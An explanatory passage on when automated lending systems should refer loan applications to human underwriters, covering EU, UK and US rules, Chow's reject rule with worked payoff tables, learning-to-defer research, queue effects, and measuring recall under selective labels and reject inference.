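Mortgage buyers have gone further, because they can write conditions into their contracts. Freddie Mac's rules on AI took effect on March 3, 2026, according to National Mortgage News' *Freddie Mac issues updates mandating AI governance*. Fannie Mae followed with *Governance framework on use of artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), which requires lenders to have policies for managing AI risks. It took effect on August 6 and also covers software run by vendors and subcontractors, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Fannie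 Mae AI Governance Deadline Arrives Aug. 6* (2026). So a small mortgage company that no bank supervisor examines may have firmer obligations over its AI than a large bank has under SR 26-2.

### Human intervention in Europe and the United Kingdom

US rules concentrate on when the lender answers and why. European law gives more attention to whether a person took part.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A lender may still automate the decision if that is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the applicant explicitly consents. If it relies on the contract or on consent, it must let the applicant obtain human intervention,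 give their view and contest the result.

A lender cannot always avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign off on a credit agency's score. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A lender had denied a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score, and she asked the agency to explain the score and delete some of her data. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. The German court that referred the case had observed that a poor score almost always led to denial.

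By the same reasoning, an underwriter who denies nearly everyone the software refers may add little human decision-making. The judgment doesn't settle what happens when an agency returns no score. Article 22 applies to decisions, so an applicant would have to argue that returning no score is a decision when it reliably leads to denial.

The revised Consumer Credit Directive, which the EU adopted in 2023, gives consumers rights when a lender assesses their creditworthiness with automated processing of personal data. They can ask for a clear explanation, express a view, and request a human review of both the assessment and the decision. A lender that denies the loan must tell the applicant about these rights. The directive covers most consumer credit up to €100,000 but not mortgages. It required member states to apply their new national rules from November 20, 2026. If a country is late in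 adopting those rules, borrowers generally can't enforce the directive against a private lender in court.

The EU's AI Act treats software that scores people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Developers must design this software so that a person can understand its limits, watch for over-reliance on its output, and disregard or reverse a result. Lenders must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. These duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027. They don't require a person to review each application, so a lender could comply while automating every approval and denial, as long as competent staff oversee the system and can step in.

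Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK version of Article 22 with new rules that took effect in February 2026. Lenders can now make fully automated decisions in most cases without qualifying for one of the old exceptions, though tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. Lenders must still tell applicants about significant automated decisions and let them respond, contest the result and obtain human intervention. The Act counts a decision as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", and lenders must consider the extent of profiling, among other things, when judging whether human involvement was meaningful.

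### How far the law favours refusal

Under the FHA's rule, a lender can't deny a loan on the model's result alone, which suggests that sending doubtful cases to a person is the legally safest choice. European law supports that conclusion much less. A lender in Germany or Britain can often use forced response with an appeal, in which software denies an application at once and a person becomes involved only if the applicant objects.

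Another limit of appeals is that they can recover missed approvals but do almost nothing about hallucinated ones. The woman might contest a denial caused by a stranger's late payment, but she is unlikely to complain if the system invents a verified income and approves her. The duty to give reasons has the same limit because it applies only after a denial.

Separate rules on affordability address unsupported approvals. For most US mortgages, a lender must make a good-faith judgment that the borrower can repay, and must verify the income it relies on with reasonably reliable records. The revised EU directive allows a lender to grant credit only if its assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to meet the obligations. Both rules make it risky to approve an application that lacks income information. But neither requires the lender to seek out that information, and a US lender may deny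 the application as incomplete. A system that denies everyone with missing evidence can therefore comply with these rules and still turn away many good borrowers.

Involving a person also doesn't guarantee that anyone thinks about the case. In guidelines from 2018, European privacy regulators warn companies against fabricating human involvement and say a reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision. This standard is useful but difficult to check from outside, because the file looks the same whether the reviewer signed after twenty seconds or an hour. Regulation B requires accurate reasons from the underwriter's review but sets no minimum for the review itself.

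Deadlines can make this worse. Suppose a US lender refers 200 complete applications a day and its underwriters can properly review 150. The queue grows by 50 a day, so after 90 days it holds 4,500 files and a new one waits 30 days. From then on, the lender will miss the Regulation B deadline unless it hires more underwriters, refers fewer cases, or cuts the time spent on each file by a quarter. Cutting the time is the cheapest option, and applicants would have no way of knowing that their files had been reviewed less carefully.

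## When sending a case to a person pays

Lenders can largely choose how many applications to refer to a person, except in special cases such as FHA mortgages. The usual method for deciding how many are worth referring comes from work on early machines that read printed text.

### Chow's rule

Poor printing or a reading machine's own electronics will distort some of the printed characters it has to read. The machine can guess, or withhold an answer and leave the character to someone else. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) treated this choice as a problem of minimising expected loss, which led to the rule that the machine should withhold an answer whenever the expected loss from its best guess exceeds the loss from refusing.

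Suppose a wrong guess costs $1 and a refusal costs 10 cents. If the best guess has a 95% chance of being right, guessing costs 5 cents on average, so the machine should guess. At 80%, guessing costs 20 cents on average, so the machine should refuse. The break-even point is 90%. If there are only two possible answers, the better guess is right at least half the time, so refusing never saves money if it costs 50 cents or more.

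In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) then showed how to calculate a system's error rate from how its refusal rate changes with the threshold. Characters at a 90% threshold each have about a 10% chance of being misread, so refusing 100 more of them prevents about 10 errors and loses 90 correct readings. At a 99% threshold, refusing another 100 prevents only one error. As the threshold rises, each further refusal is less likely to prevent an error.

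Lending differs from reading handwritten digits in two ways. A default usually costs the lender much more than turning away a good borrower, and the person who takes over the case can also be wrong. A clerk can nearly always read a smudged 7, but an underwriter reviewing a borderline applicant is making another forecast.

### What referral is worth to a lender

To adapt the rule, let:

- *p* be the applicant's probability of default
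- *g* be the lender's gain on a repaid loan
- *L* be its loss on a default
- *c* be the cost of a review
- *a* be the share of good borrowers whom the reviewer approves
- *b* be the share of bad borrowers whom the reviewer approves

The lender's three options then have these expected values:

- **Approve:** (1 − *p*)*g* − *pL*
- **Deny:** 0
- **Refer:** (1 − *p*)*ag* − *pbL* − *c*

In the referral formula, the lender earns *g* on each good borrower who passes review, loses *L* on each bad borrower who passes, and pays for every review.

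The lender in the earlier example earns $1,000 on a repaid loan and loses $6,000 on a default. If a review costs $50 and the reviewer approves 80% of good borrowers and 40% of bad ones, then approving a borrower whose probability of default is *p* is worth 1,000 − 7,000*p* dollars on average, and referring the case is worth 750 − 3,200*p*. (These figures are invented.)

| Default risk | Approve | Refer | Deny | Best choice |
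|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $790 | $654 | $0 | Approve |
| 8.3% | $419 | $484 | $0 | Refer |
| 11.9% | $167 | $369 | $0 | Refer |
| 20% | −$400 | $110 | $0 | Refer |
| 30% | −$1,100 | −$210 | $0 | Deny |

As before, a forced-response lender would approve everyone below *g*/(*g* + *L*), or 14.3%. With referral available, there are two cutoffs:

- Referral beats approval above ((1 − *a*)*g* + *c*) / ((1 − *a*)*g* + (1 − *b*)*L*), which is 6.6%.
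- Referral beats denial below (*ag* − *c*) / (*ag* + *bL*), which is 23.4%.

The range between them is the referral band. The woman who wants $10,000 falls inside it whether the stranger's late payment is included (11.9%) or not (8.3%).

Referral helps most at 14.3%, where approving and denying both have an expected value of zero. Referring a case there is worth *gL*(*a* − *b*)/(*g* + *L*), or $343, before subtracting the cost of the review. If a review costs more than that, no case is worth referring, and the lender should decide every case without review.

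Among applicants with a 14.3% risk of default, the reviewer in this example makes the right call 77% of the time, while approving everyone would be right 86% of the time. She is still worth paying because she stops 60% of the defaults, and each default costs six times as much as turning away a good borrower. A lender that compared its underwriters with its software on accuracy alone could easily abandon a profitable review process.

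The same mistake could lead a lender to send reviewers to the wrong files. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, show that to get the most cases right, a limited review budget should go to cases with predicted probabilities closest to 50%. They acknowledge that unequal costs call for a different objective. With the payoffs above, a lender should deny, without review, an applicant with a 50% chance of defaulting.

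### Four premises behind referral

Referring everyone in the band raises the lender's expected profit if its risk estimates are calibrated, its reviewers have information the model lacks, their time is affordable, and waiting does no harm.

Chow's derivation assumes that the system knows the true probabilities, but Sousa and Cardoso point out that real systems usually don't. Miscalibrated estimates lead a lender to approve some applicants it should refer and to refer some it shouldn't. Suppose a group's true risk is one and a half times the model's estimate. The lender approves an applicant it rates at 6%, whose true risk is 9%, and earns $92 less on average than if it had referred her. It refers an applicant it rates at 20%, whose true risk is 30%, and loses $210 on average because the reviewer still approves 40% of applicants who would default.

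*Multiple Reject Thresholds* confirms that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each class and reports better results on remote-sensing images. A lender could similarly use past results to tune the two edges of its band, instead of deriving both from a probability it doesn't fully trust.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguous cases, where the model can't separate the possible answers, from novel ones, which are unlike anything in its training data. The referral band catches ambiguous applicants, but it can miss novel ones even when the model's estimates are calibrated, because a model may give a confident score to a case it has no basis for judging.

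The band isn't designed to catch missing evidence either. Suppose an applicant's income is unverified, but the rest of her file puts her risk at 3%. Approval is worth $790 and referral $654, so the formula selects approval, even if the lender's rules require a verified income. That would be a hallucinated approval, even though it would be profitable on average. A lender that wants to prevent such approvals has to rule out approval whenever a decisive fact is missing. It should then refer every such applicant whose risk is below 23.4%, including those at 3%, or ask them for the missing document if that is cheaper.

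The premise about reviewers is probably the most important. If a reviewer approves good and bad borrowers at the same rate, so that *a* equals *b*, referral amounts to approving a random share of applicants and adding the cost of review. It can't beat the better of approving and denying, and the band vanishes at any positive review cost. This holds whether the reviewer approves every file or half of them at random. If a review costs $50, *a* must exceed *b* by at least 5.8 percentage points for the band to exist.

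At the other extreme, a perfect reviewer would make referral worthwhile for every applicant between 0.8% and 95%. Muric and Minton assume perfect reviewers in their simulations, which simplifies the mathematics, but a lender that made the same assumption would refer nearly every applicant.

Reviewers can also become less accurate when most of the cases a system sends them have the same answer. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) had 226 people each classify 150 galaxy images, all from a set that a model had deferred, as smooth or not smooth. People classified 72% of the smooth galaxies correctly when half the images in their queue were smooth, but only 62% when 90% were. They also got worse at classifying galaxies that were not smooth when those dominated the queue. People may expect a mix of answers and start to doubt themselves after a long run of identical ones,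 but the evidence for this explanation is exploratory.

Referral systems can easily send people a disproportionate share of cases from one group. In a test on chest X-rays, Pesenti and colleagues set three deferral methods to refer about 10% of images. The methods referred 38–48% of images in the rarer class, which made up only 3% of the training data.

A lender's queue would be lopsided too, since 88% of referred applicants would repay if their average default risk were 12%. Suppose this imbalance makes reviewers worse at recognising good borrowers, so that *a* falls from 0.8 to 0.7. The band shrinks to 9.0–21.0%, and the woman at 8.3% is no longer worth referring. Underwriters have more training than the people in the galaxy study, so the effect on them may be smaller. But a lender shouldn't measure its reviewers on a random sample of files and assume they will do as well on the referred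 ones.

Whether review pays depends heavily on the size of the loan. If the gain and loss are a tenth as large, as they might be for a $1,000 loan, review is worth at most $34, so a $50 review never pays. On very large loans, the fee hardly matters, but even a free review would be worthwhile only between 5.3% and 25%. Outside that range, the reviewer's mistakes cost more than the ones she prevents.

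Delay lowers *a*, because losing a good borrower during the wait has the same effect as denying her. If a quarter of good borrowers leave during review and no bad ones do, *a* falls to 0.6 and the band narrows to 11.3–18.3%. If half of them leave, *a* falls to 0.4, the same as *b*, and the review is worthless. Bad borrowers would leave too, but the people with other offers are likely to be the better risks.

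### Learning to defer

The formulas above assume a reviewer is equally good with every file. In practice, she may know a lot about self-employed applicants but have nothing to add on a salaried employee with a complete record.

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced "learning to defer", in which a system either decides a case or passes it to a reviewer. The training score counts the model's error on cases the system decides and the reviewer's error on cases it passes on. Training adjusts predictions and referrals together to make the total error as small as possible. A rule like Chow's, which assigns the same penalty to every refusal, is the special case in which the reviewer's expected loss is the same for every case.

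A rule based only on the model's confidence can lead to the opposite decision from one that also considers how accurate the person is. Madras and colleagues imagine a model that is bad at detecting unpigmented melanomas, working with a doctor who is even worse at it. The confidence rule would send these cases to the doctor, but the patients would do better with the model's uncertain answer. Similarly, if a reviewer is biased against a group of people, referring more of them to that reviewer could increase the number of wrong denials.

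Consider two applicants rated at 11.9%. One is the woman whose file includes a stranger's late payment, which an underwriter has a fair chance of spotting. The other has an ordinary, complete file with no new information for the underwriter, who would approve 80% of such applicants whether or not they would repay. Approving the second applicant immediately is worth $167, while referring him is worth $84. A single referral band sends both to review, but a system that had learned the underwriter's strengths would refer only the woman.

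*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) shows how to use samples of an expert's past decisions to learn when to refer a case to that expert. If all errors are equally bad and referral is free, the ideal system refers a case whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model. Mozannar and Sontag train the model and the referral rule together, so the model can be fitted mainly to cases the expert handles badly.

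Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, argue that a jointly trained model will perform worst on the cases it usually passes on, because it never learned to handle them. This is a drawback for a lender when, for example, half the underwriters are on holiday and the software has to decide those cases itself.

Separate training avoids that problem. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) leaves an existing model unchanged and trains only the rule for when to defer. The ideal rule in this setting is Chow's rule with a reviewer added, so the model defers when its expected loss exceeds the reviewer's by at least the cost of asking. This approach seems more practical for a lender that already has a working scorecard.

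Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) conclude in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* that effective automation depends on estimating both algorithmic and human error case by case. Human error is difficult to estimate in lending because of the selective labels problem. Mozannar and Sontag's method compares each expert decision with the right answer, but when an underwriter denies an applicant, nobody observes whether that person would have repaid.

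A lender can partly get around this by using its risk estimates. Suppose it refers 1,000 people with an average estimated risk of 12%, so it expects 880 good borrowers and 120 bad ones. If its reviewers approve 752 of the 1,000, of whom 704 repay and 48 default, then *a*, the share of good borrowers approved, is 704/880, or 0.8, and *b*, the share of bad borrowers approved, is 48/120, or 0.4. But this works only if the risk estimates are calibrated for the referred group, and the lender can't check them on the 248 people it turned down.

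### When the reviewers are busy

With the original payoffs, referral gains the lender the most for an applicant at 14.3%, where it is worth $293 after the review fee. The gain falls to zero at the edges of the band, so a lender that can't review everyone should start with applicants in the middle and work outwards.

That advice assumes equal loans. In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) criticise fixed pairs of cutoffs partly because a case outside the borderline band can deserve review more than one inside it. They study social media posts, but the same applies to loans. An applicant with a 6% risk, just outside the band, might want a loan ten times larger. If the gain and loss are also ten times larger, a $50 review of her file is worth $230 more than immediate approval. Reviewing the woman at 11.9% is worth $202 more.

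Capacity also matters when reviewers differ. Alves and colleagues, most of whom work at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, built a system that estimates each analyst's chance of being right on each case. A solver then divides the cases between the analysts and the software within everyone's workload limit. The system needs only one analyst's decision on each past case, which is all most companies have. In tests on synthetic bank-account applications, it reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. The nine analysts were also simulated, so the tests show that the method can exploit differences between reviewers, but they don't measure how large those differences are in a real team.

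Fixed limits don't account for a backlog. Lykouris and Weng's algorithm sends a post to review only if the loss this is likely to avoid exceeds the loss from the extra delay, which it estimates from the number of similar posts already waiting. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, derive a similar rule for language models that can pass questions to experts. Their rule includes both the expert's fee and the congestion a referral causes, so the confidence a model needs to answer alone depends on the length of the queue. In their test on medical questions, accounting for the queue made a difference when the experts fell behind, but not when they finished each question before the next one arrived.

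Suppose each day of waiting costs a lender $5 per file in lost business. A referral then costs $50 for the review if there is no queue, and $200 with the 30-day backlog described earlier. The higher cost shrinks the band from 6.6–23.4% to 10.5–18.8%. If applications keep arriving, $200 is an underestimate, because each referred file also delays those behind it.

The lender should therefore refer the woman at 8.3% on a quiet day and approve her immediately on a busy one. An applicant at 20% fares worse under the same policy, because he gets a review on a quiet day and an immediate denial on a busy one. This makes sense for the lender, but it would be hard to explain to him why the decision depended on how many other people had applied.

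Both queueing studies assume that a reviewer finds the right answer, so every review produces data that can improve the software. Saketos and colleagues' algorithm deliberately defers more cases while there is little data on the model's reliability. A lender can't copy this directly, because an underwriter can only give an opinion about whether someone will repay, and the lender finds out by making the loan and waiting.

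### Adding the applicant's costs

These calculations count only the lender's money. A missed good borrower costs the lender $1,000 in lost profit, but she may also lose a car she needs for work or have to borrow elsewhere at a higher rate. *FiFAR* (2023), a dataset for testing referral systems on fraud in bank-account applications, similarly warns that a false alarm can leave someone unable to open an account or get credit.

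Suppose a loan is worth $1,000 to a borrower who repays it, a default costs the borrower $2,000 through fees and a damaged credit record, and waiting for a review costs each referred applicant $50. Adding these to the lender's original figures gives a combined gain of $2,000 on a good loan, a combined loss of $8,000 on a default, and a review cost of $100. The forced cutoff rises from 14.3% to 20%, and the referral band moves from 6.6–23.4% to 9.6–31.3%. The woman at 8.3% now falls below the band, so it makes sense to approve her immediately.

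Counting applicants' gains and losses doesn't always favour more lending. If a default cost the borrower $10,000, perhaps because she lost her home, the forced cutoff would fall to 11.1% and the band would move down to 5.0–18.8%. The $6,000 the lender loses on a default is also debatable, since part of it may be money the borrower has kept or spent.

With the smaller default cost, a review is justified for an applicant at 30% once we count her own interests. But by its own figures, the lender loses an average of $210 on each such review, so it has no commercial reason to offer one.

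## How refusal changes the share of good borrowers approved

A referral policy can raise a lender's profit and still turn away more good borrowers than requiring the system to decide every application would. The share of creditworthy applicants who are approved (recall) depends heavily on what happens to applicants after the system refers them.

### Four outcomes for the same applicants

Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans and 850 of them would repay. The system approves 600 applicants, of whom 580 are good, and denies 200, of whom 100 are good. It refers the other 200, of whom 170 are good. A forced-response version would approve 100 of those 200, including 90 good borrowers, and deny the rest. (These figures are invented.)

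As before, the lender earns $1,000 on a good loan, loses $6,000 on a default and pays $50 for a review. Its reviewers approve 80% of good borrowers and 40% of bad ones.

| | Good borrowers approved | Bad borrowers approved | Recall | Bad share of approvals | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced response | 670 | 30 | 78.8% | 4.3% | $490,000 |
| Refusal without review | 580 | 20 | 68.2% | 3.3% | $460,000 |
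| Refusal, then review | 716 | 32 | 84.2% | 4.3% | $514,000 |
| Half the referred applicants leave before review | 648 | 26 | 76.2% | 3.9% | $487,000 |

If nobody reviews the referred files, refusal has the same effect as denying all 200 applicants. The loan book looks safer than under forced response, but the lender loses 90 good borrowers to avoid 10 bad ones. With review, the lender gains 46 good borrowers and only two bad ones.

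Recall in this example is (580 + 170*sa*) / 850, where *s* is the share of good referred applicants who stay for the review and *a* is the share of those whom the reviewer approves. It is higher than under forced response only if *sa* is above 90/170, or 53%. With *a* at 80%, the lender can lose about a third of the referred applicants before recall falls below the forced level. Profit stays above its forced level until 44% have left. If 40% leave, the lender earns more than it would under forced response but approves fewer good borrowers, so it would see no reason for concern if it looked only at its accounts.

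The last row of the table assumes that good and bad borrowers leave at the same rate. If half the good ones leave and all the bad ones stay, recall is still 76.2%, but profit drops to about $450,000, which is lower than the profit without review.

A developer could also calculate recall only on the cases the system decided. The system approved 580 of the 680 good borrowers it decided on, or 85.3%. That figure is higher than the true recall in every row of the table, and it stays the same whether the lender reviews the other 170 good borrowers or loses them all. The developer could raise it to 100% by referring everyone the system now denies.

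### The risk-coverage curve

Researchers often judge a system that can refuse by its risk-coverage curve. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes how to draw one. The researcher ranks the test cases by the system's confidence, highest first, and lets the system decide only the first case, then the first two, and so on until it decides them all. Each step gives one point on the curve, which plots selective risk (the share of decided cases that the system got wrong) against coverage (the share of all cases that it decided). If the system's confidence is informative, selective risk starts low and rises as coverage grows.

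At full coverage, the system in the example makes 210 errors in 1,000 decisions, or 21%. At 80% coverage, when it can refuse to decide, it makes 120 errors in 800, or 15%. It decides those 800 applicants the same way in both cases, so the whole improvement comes from leaving out 200 people on whom it would have been wrong 45% of the time.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, propose dividing the errors by all cases instead of only the decided ones. This "generalized risk" is 12% for the example with refusal and 21% without it. They also criticise the usual way of reducing a curve to one number, averaging the selective risk over all levels of coverage. An error in the most confident case counts at every point on the curve, and at the first point it makes the error rate 100%. In a test of 1,000 cases, such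 an error adds about eleven times as much to the average as one in the middle of the confidence ranking. With generalized risk, it adds only twice as much. Switching to generalized risk changed the ranking of methods on five of the six datasets they tested.

Generalized risk is a fairer way to compare models, but it still counts a referral as no error, and a lender needs to know what happened to the applicant after the referral. Counting errors also ignores their unequal costs. The 20 false approvals among the decided cases cost the lender $120,000, more than the $100,000 cost of the 100 missed approvals.

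Refusing the least confident cases can make a credit model look more accurate while it gets worse at separating good borrowers from bad. Pugnana and Ruggieri (2022), in *AUC-based Selective Classification*, measured this on several credit datasets. AUC is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen bad borrower as riskier than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the GiveMe dataset, a standard confidence rule lowered AUC on the decided cases from 0.861 to 0.738 as the target share of cases decided fell from 99% to 75%. A rule designed to protect AUC raised it from 0.868 to 0.904 over the same range, with some loss of accuracy.

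This is probably because only 6.7% of the GiveMe borrowers were bad. When defaults are that rare, few applicants have an estimated chance of default near 50%, and those who do are the riskiest. A rule that refuses to decide cases near 50% removes many of the bad borrowers from the test, and the remaining cases are easy to get right by predicting that everyone will repay.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

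All these measures require knowing whether every applicant would repay, which a real lender doesn't know because of selective labels. The forced-response lender in the example sees 670 loans repaid and 30 default, but learns nothing about the 300 people it denied. Its records are consistent with any recall from 69.1% (670/970), if all 300 would have repaid, to 100%, if all would have defaulted.

The same problem arises wherever a decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail. A court that holds a defendant in jail never finds out whether that person would have returned for trial.

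The uncertainty can be very large in practice. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) examines a German bank that received 9,780 applications for consumer credit and accepted 4,000, of which 169 defaulted. The other 3,831 loans were good, but it is unknown how many of the 5,780 rejected applicants would have repaid, so the bank's recall (the share of good borrowers it approved) could be anything from 40% to 100%.

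### Reject inference

Lenders have long tried to fill the gap by guessing how denied applicants would have behaved. The industry calls this reject inference, a "reject" being someone the lender denied. The guess matters a great deal for recall. Suppose approved applicants with files similar to those of the 300 denied people default 20% of the time:

| Assumption about the 300 denied applicants | Missed good borrowers | Estimated recall |
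|---|---|---|
| All would have defaulted | 0 | 100% |
| They would have defaulted twice as often as similar approved applicants | 180 | 78.8% |
| They would have defaulted as often as similar approved applicants | 240 | 73.6% |

The middle row matches the truth in this example only because the analyst happened to choose the right multiplier. Choosing a multiplier for each band of scores is a common method called parcelling.

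The bottom row relies on the most common assumption, that denied applicants would behave like approved applicants with the same recorded data. In *Balancing Performance and Reject Inclusion*, Ribeiro and Raimundo (2025) object that this extrapolates from approved applicants to people who may be quite different. Whether the assumption is reasonable depends on how the lender made its decisions. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) explain that it should hold if the lender decides only on recorded data. If staff override the scorecard for reasons they don't record, the two groups can differ even when their recorded data match.

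Referral therefore makes reject inference harder. An underwriter might deny one of two applicants with the same score because of something she heard on the phone. The approved applicant's repayment is then weak evidence of whether the denied one would have repaid. A forced-response system denies more of the good borrowers in this example, but its denials are easier to study.

A more cautious approach is to state how wrong the assumption could be and report the resulting range. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) limits how far the odds of default can differ between observed and hidden cases with the same data. The paper uses this limit to bound a model's largest errors, but it can also bound recall. Approved applicants with a 20% default rate have odds of 1 to 4. If the odds for denied applicants are between half and twice that, between 11% and 33% of them would default, and recall lies between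 71.5% and 77.0%. That range excludes the true recall of 78.8%, because the true odds for denied applicants are 2.7 times those for approved applicants. A limit of three gives a range of 70.8% to 79.6%, which includes the true recall. Collecting more records of the same kind doesn't narrow the range or show which limit is right.

Some statistical methods are meant to avoid the need to choose a limit. One requires a "shadow variable", a fact about applicants that predicts repayment but has no bearing on who gets a loan once repayment and the other facts are taken into account. Bücker helped apply this method to the German bank in a 2013 study and has now checked whether the bank's data could support it. The 2013 study used months at the current address as the shadow variable. This had almost no connection with approval, as required, but it also barely predicted default, scoring 0.33 on a test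 where the usual minimum is 10.

None of the bank's other 12 characteristics worked as a shadow variable. Only the credit bureau score predicted default well enough, but it was also one of the strongest influences on approval. Bücker found the same problem in 1.8 million applications to the US platform Lending Club from 2014. Lenders base approval on whatever predicts default, so their data are unlikely to contain a usable shadow variable.

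### A test with randomly approved loans

Kozodoi and colleagues studied borrowers whom a lender had approved at random, a group most researchers have no data on. The lender, Monedo, made very small loans in Spain and decided applications automatically. Of the 39,579 applicants it accepted in the usual way, 39% went at least three months without paying. Among 1,967 applicants it approved at random, 66% did.

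The study doesn't report Monedo's recall, but its figures allow a rough estimate. If 66% of all applicants are bad, 340 in every 1,000 are good. Monedo historically accepted 20–40% of applicants. At 20%, it would approve 200 people, of whom 122 would be good, a recall of 36%. At 40%, it would approve 244 good borrowers, a recall of 72%. This assumes that the random sample and the ordinary loans come from comparable groups of applicants. The study's dataset also contains about twice as many accepted as rejected applications, which doesn't match the historical acceptance rate, so the estimate could be far from the true recall.

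The random sample also let Kozodoi and colleagues test nine ways of correcting a scorecard for the missing outcomes. Only four ranked better overall than ignoring denied applicants. Treating every denied applicant as bad did worst, raising the share of bad borrowers among the applicants a scorecard would accept from 23.9% with no correction to 31.4%. Their own method did best, lowering the share to 22.1%. It adds denied applicants to the training data only if they are neither too similar to accepted ones nor too different, and a simple model makes a confident prediction about them.

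At a 30% acceptance rate, that improvement would add about five good borrowers per 1,000 applicants and raise recall by roughly 1.6 percentage points. *Reject Inference* (2025) describes a continuing dispute over whether such methods produce moderate gains or the gains are only luck. Monedo's results suggest that the best method helps slightly and the crudest carries a real risk of harm, but they come from one lender with an extremely high default rate.

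It was easier to estimate a scorecard's quality than to improve it. When Kozodoi and colleagues tested scorecards only on accepted loans, their estimates of AUC were typically off by 0.12. The typical error fell to 0.01 when they added the denied applicants, gave each one a random outcome based on the chance of default from an earlier score, and averaged the results over many repetitions. This method assumes that the earlier scores are roughly right for denied applicants, but in simulations it was still more accurate than testing on accepted loans alone when those scores were badly wrong.

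### What random approval costs

Approving some denied applicants at random requires far weaker assumptions than reject inference. Every kind of denied applicant must have some chance of approval, and the loans must have the same terms as ordinary ones. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) calls a test on borrowers approved this way the "acid test" of reject inference, but notes that it is very expensive.

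In the forced-response example, 180 of the 300 denied applicants would repay and 120 would default. Approving one at random loses the lender $1,800 on average. To estimate the share of good borrowers among denied applicants to within five percentage points, the lender would need to approve about 370, at an expected cost of $666,000, which is more than it earns from 1,000 ordinary applicants. Very small loans make the experiment much cheaper, but some of the people who receive them will still have debts they can't repay.

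A lender can reduce the cost by choosing which outcomes to look for. In experiments on loans with known outcomes, Mansouri hid some of the outcomes, then recovered about 16% of them. Recovering those that mattered most to the estimate removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty, compared with 16% when the cases were chosen at random. These figures are for a model's largest errors at a fixed threshold, and the gain for recall could be different. A lender might also learn some outcomes without making a loan, by checking whether people it denied repaid another lender, but this assumes that those who found credit elsewhere resemble those who didn't.

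### Comparing lenient and strict reviewers

Referral creates one source of evidence that a single fixed cutoff doesn't. More lenient reviewers approve some applicants whom their colleagues would have denied, and the lender can then see whether those applicants repay. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), which concerns patients after cardiac arrest, describes using such differences between decision-makers as a way to avoid guessing every missing outcome.

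Suppose a lender randomly gives each of two underwriters 1,000 referred files. The lenient one approves 800 applicants, of whom 60 default, and the strict one approves 600, of whom 30 default. The lenient underwriter has approved 740 good borrowers and the strict one 570. Since their files should contain about the same number of good borrowers, the strict underwriter has missed at least 170, allowing for chance differences between the two sets of files.

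The lenient underwriter's 200 extra approvals brought 30 extra defaults. If she would approve everyone her stricter colleague would, then 15% of the applicants they disagree about would default. That assumption often fails, because one underwriter may worry about debts and another about unstable work. With these payoffs, the extra approvals lose the lender $10,000, so the strict underwriter was right to deny these applicants on profit grounds, even though most would have repaid.

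The comparison is not valid if the lender gives its hardest files to its most experienced staff. It also can't measure how many good borrowers both underwriters would deny, or how many the system denied before an underwriter saw the file.

A lender can use the same idea to compare forced response with referral by randomly assigning each new applicant to one design and later counting the loans repaid under each. In the example, referral with review produces 716 good loans per 1,000 applicants and forced response produces 670. The number of creditworthy applicants is unknown but should be nearly the same in both groups, so referral's recall is about 7% higher in relative terms. The lender would need several thousand applicants to be confident of a difference this small, and it would have to count applicants who left during the wait as not approved.

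## How a system can tell which cases to refuse

A lender may doubt a decision because the applicant's risk is near the cutoff, because the applicant is unlike anyone in its past data, or because it lacks a fact it needs. Suppose three people apply to the lender that refers everyone with an estimated risk between 6.6% and 23.4%:

- The woman who wants $10,000 has a stranger's late payment on her file, and the scorecard rates her at 11.9%.
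- A fisherman receives his share of the catch twice a year. The scorecard learned from people with monthly pay, so it takes his large deposits for wealth and rates him at 4%.
- A bus driver has an excellent credit history, and the scorecard rates her at 3%. But her payslip is missing, and the lender's rules require a verified income.

The band refers only the woman. Moving its lower edge down to 3% would refer the other two as well, but it would also refer everyone with an ordinary, complete file rated between 3% and 6.6%.

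### Score bands and calibration

A band works as intended only if about 6.6% of loans with an estimated risk of 6.6% default. To check, a lender groups past loans by estimated risk and counts the defaults. If it rated 1,000 loans at about 6% and 90 of them defaulted instead of 60, its estimates in that range are a third too low.

The lender can correct the scores without rebuilding the model. Temperature scaling divides every applicant's sum *s* by the same number, chosen to fit past outcomes. Dividing the woman's sum of −2.0 by 1.25 gives −1.6, which raises her estimated risk from 11.9% to 16.8%. Isotonic regression instead replaces each score with the default rate observed among borrowers with similar scores, and a higher score never gets a lower rate.

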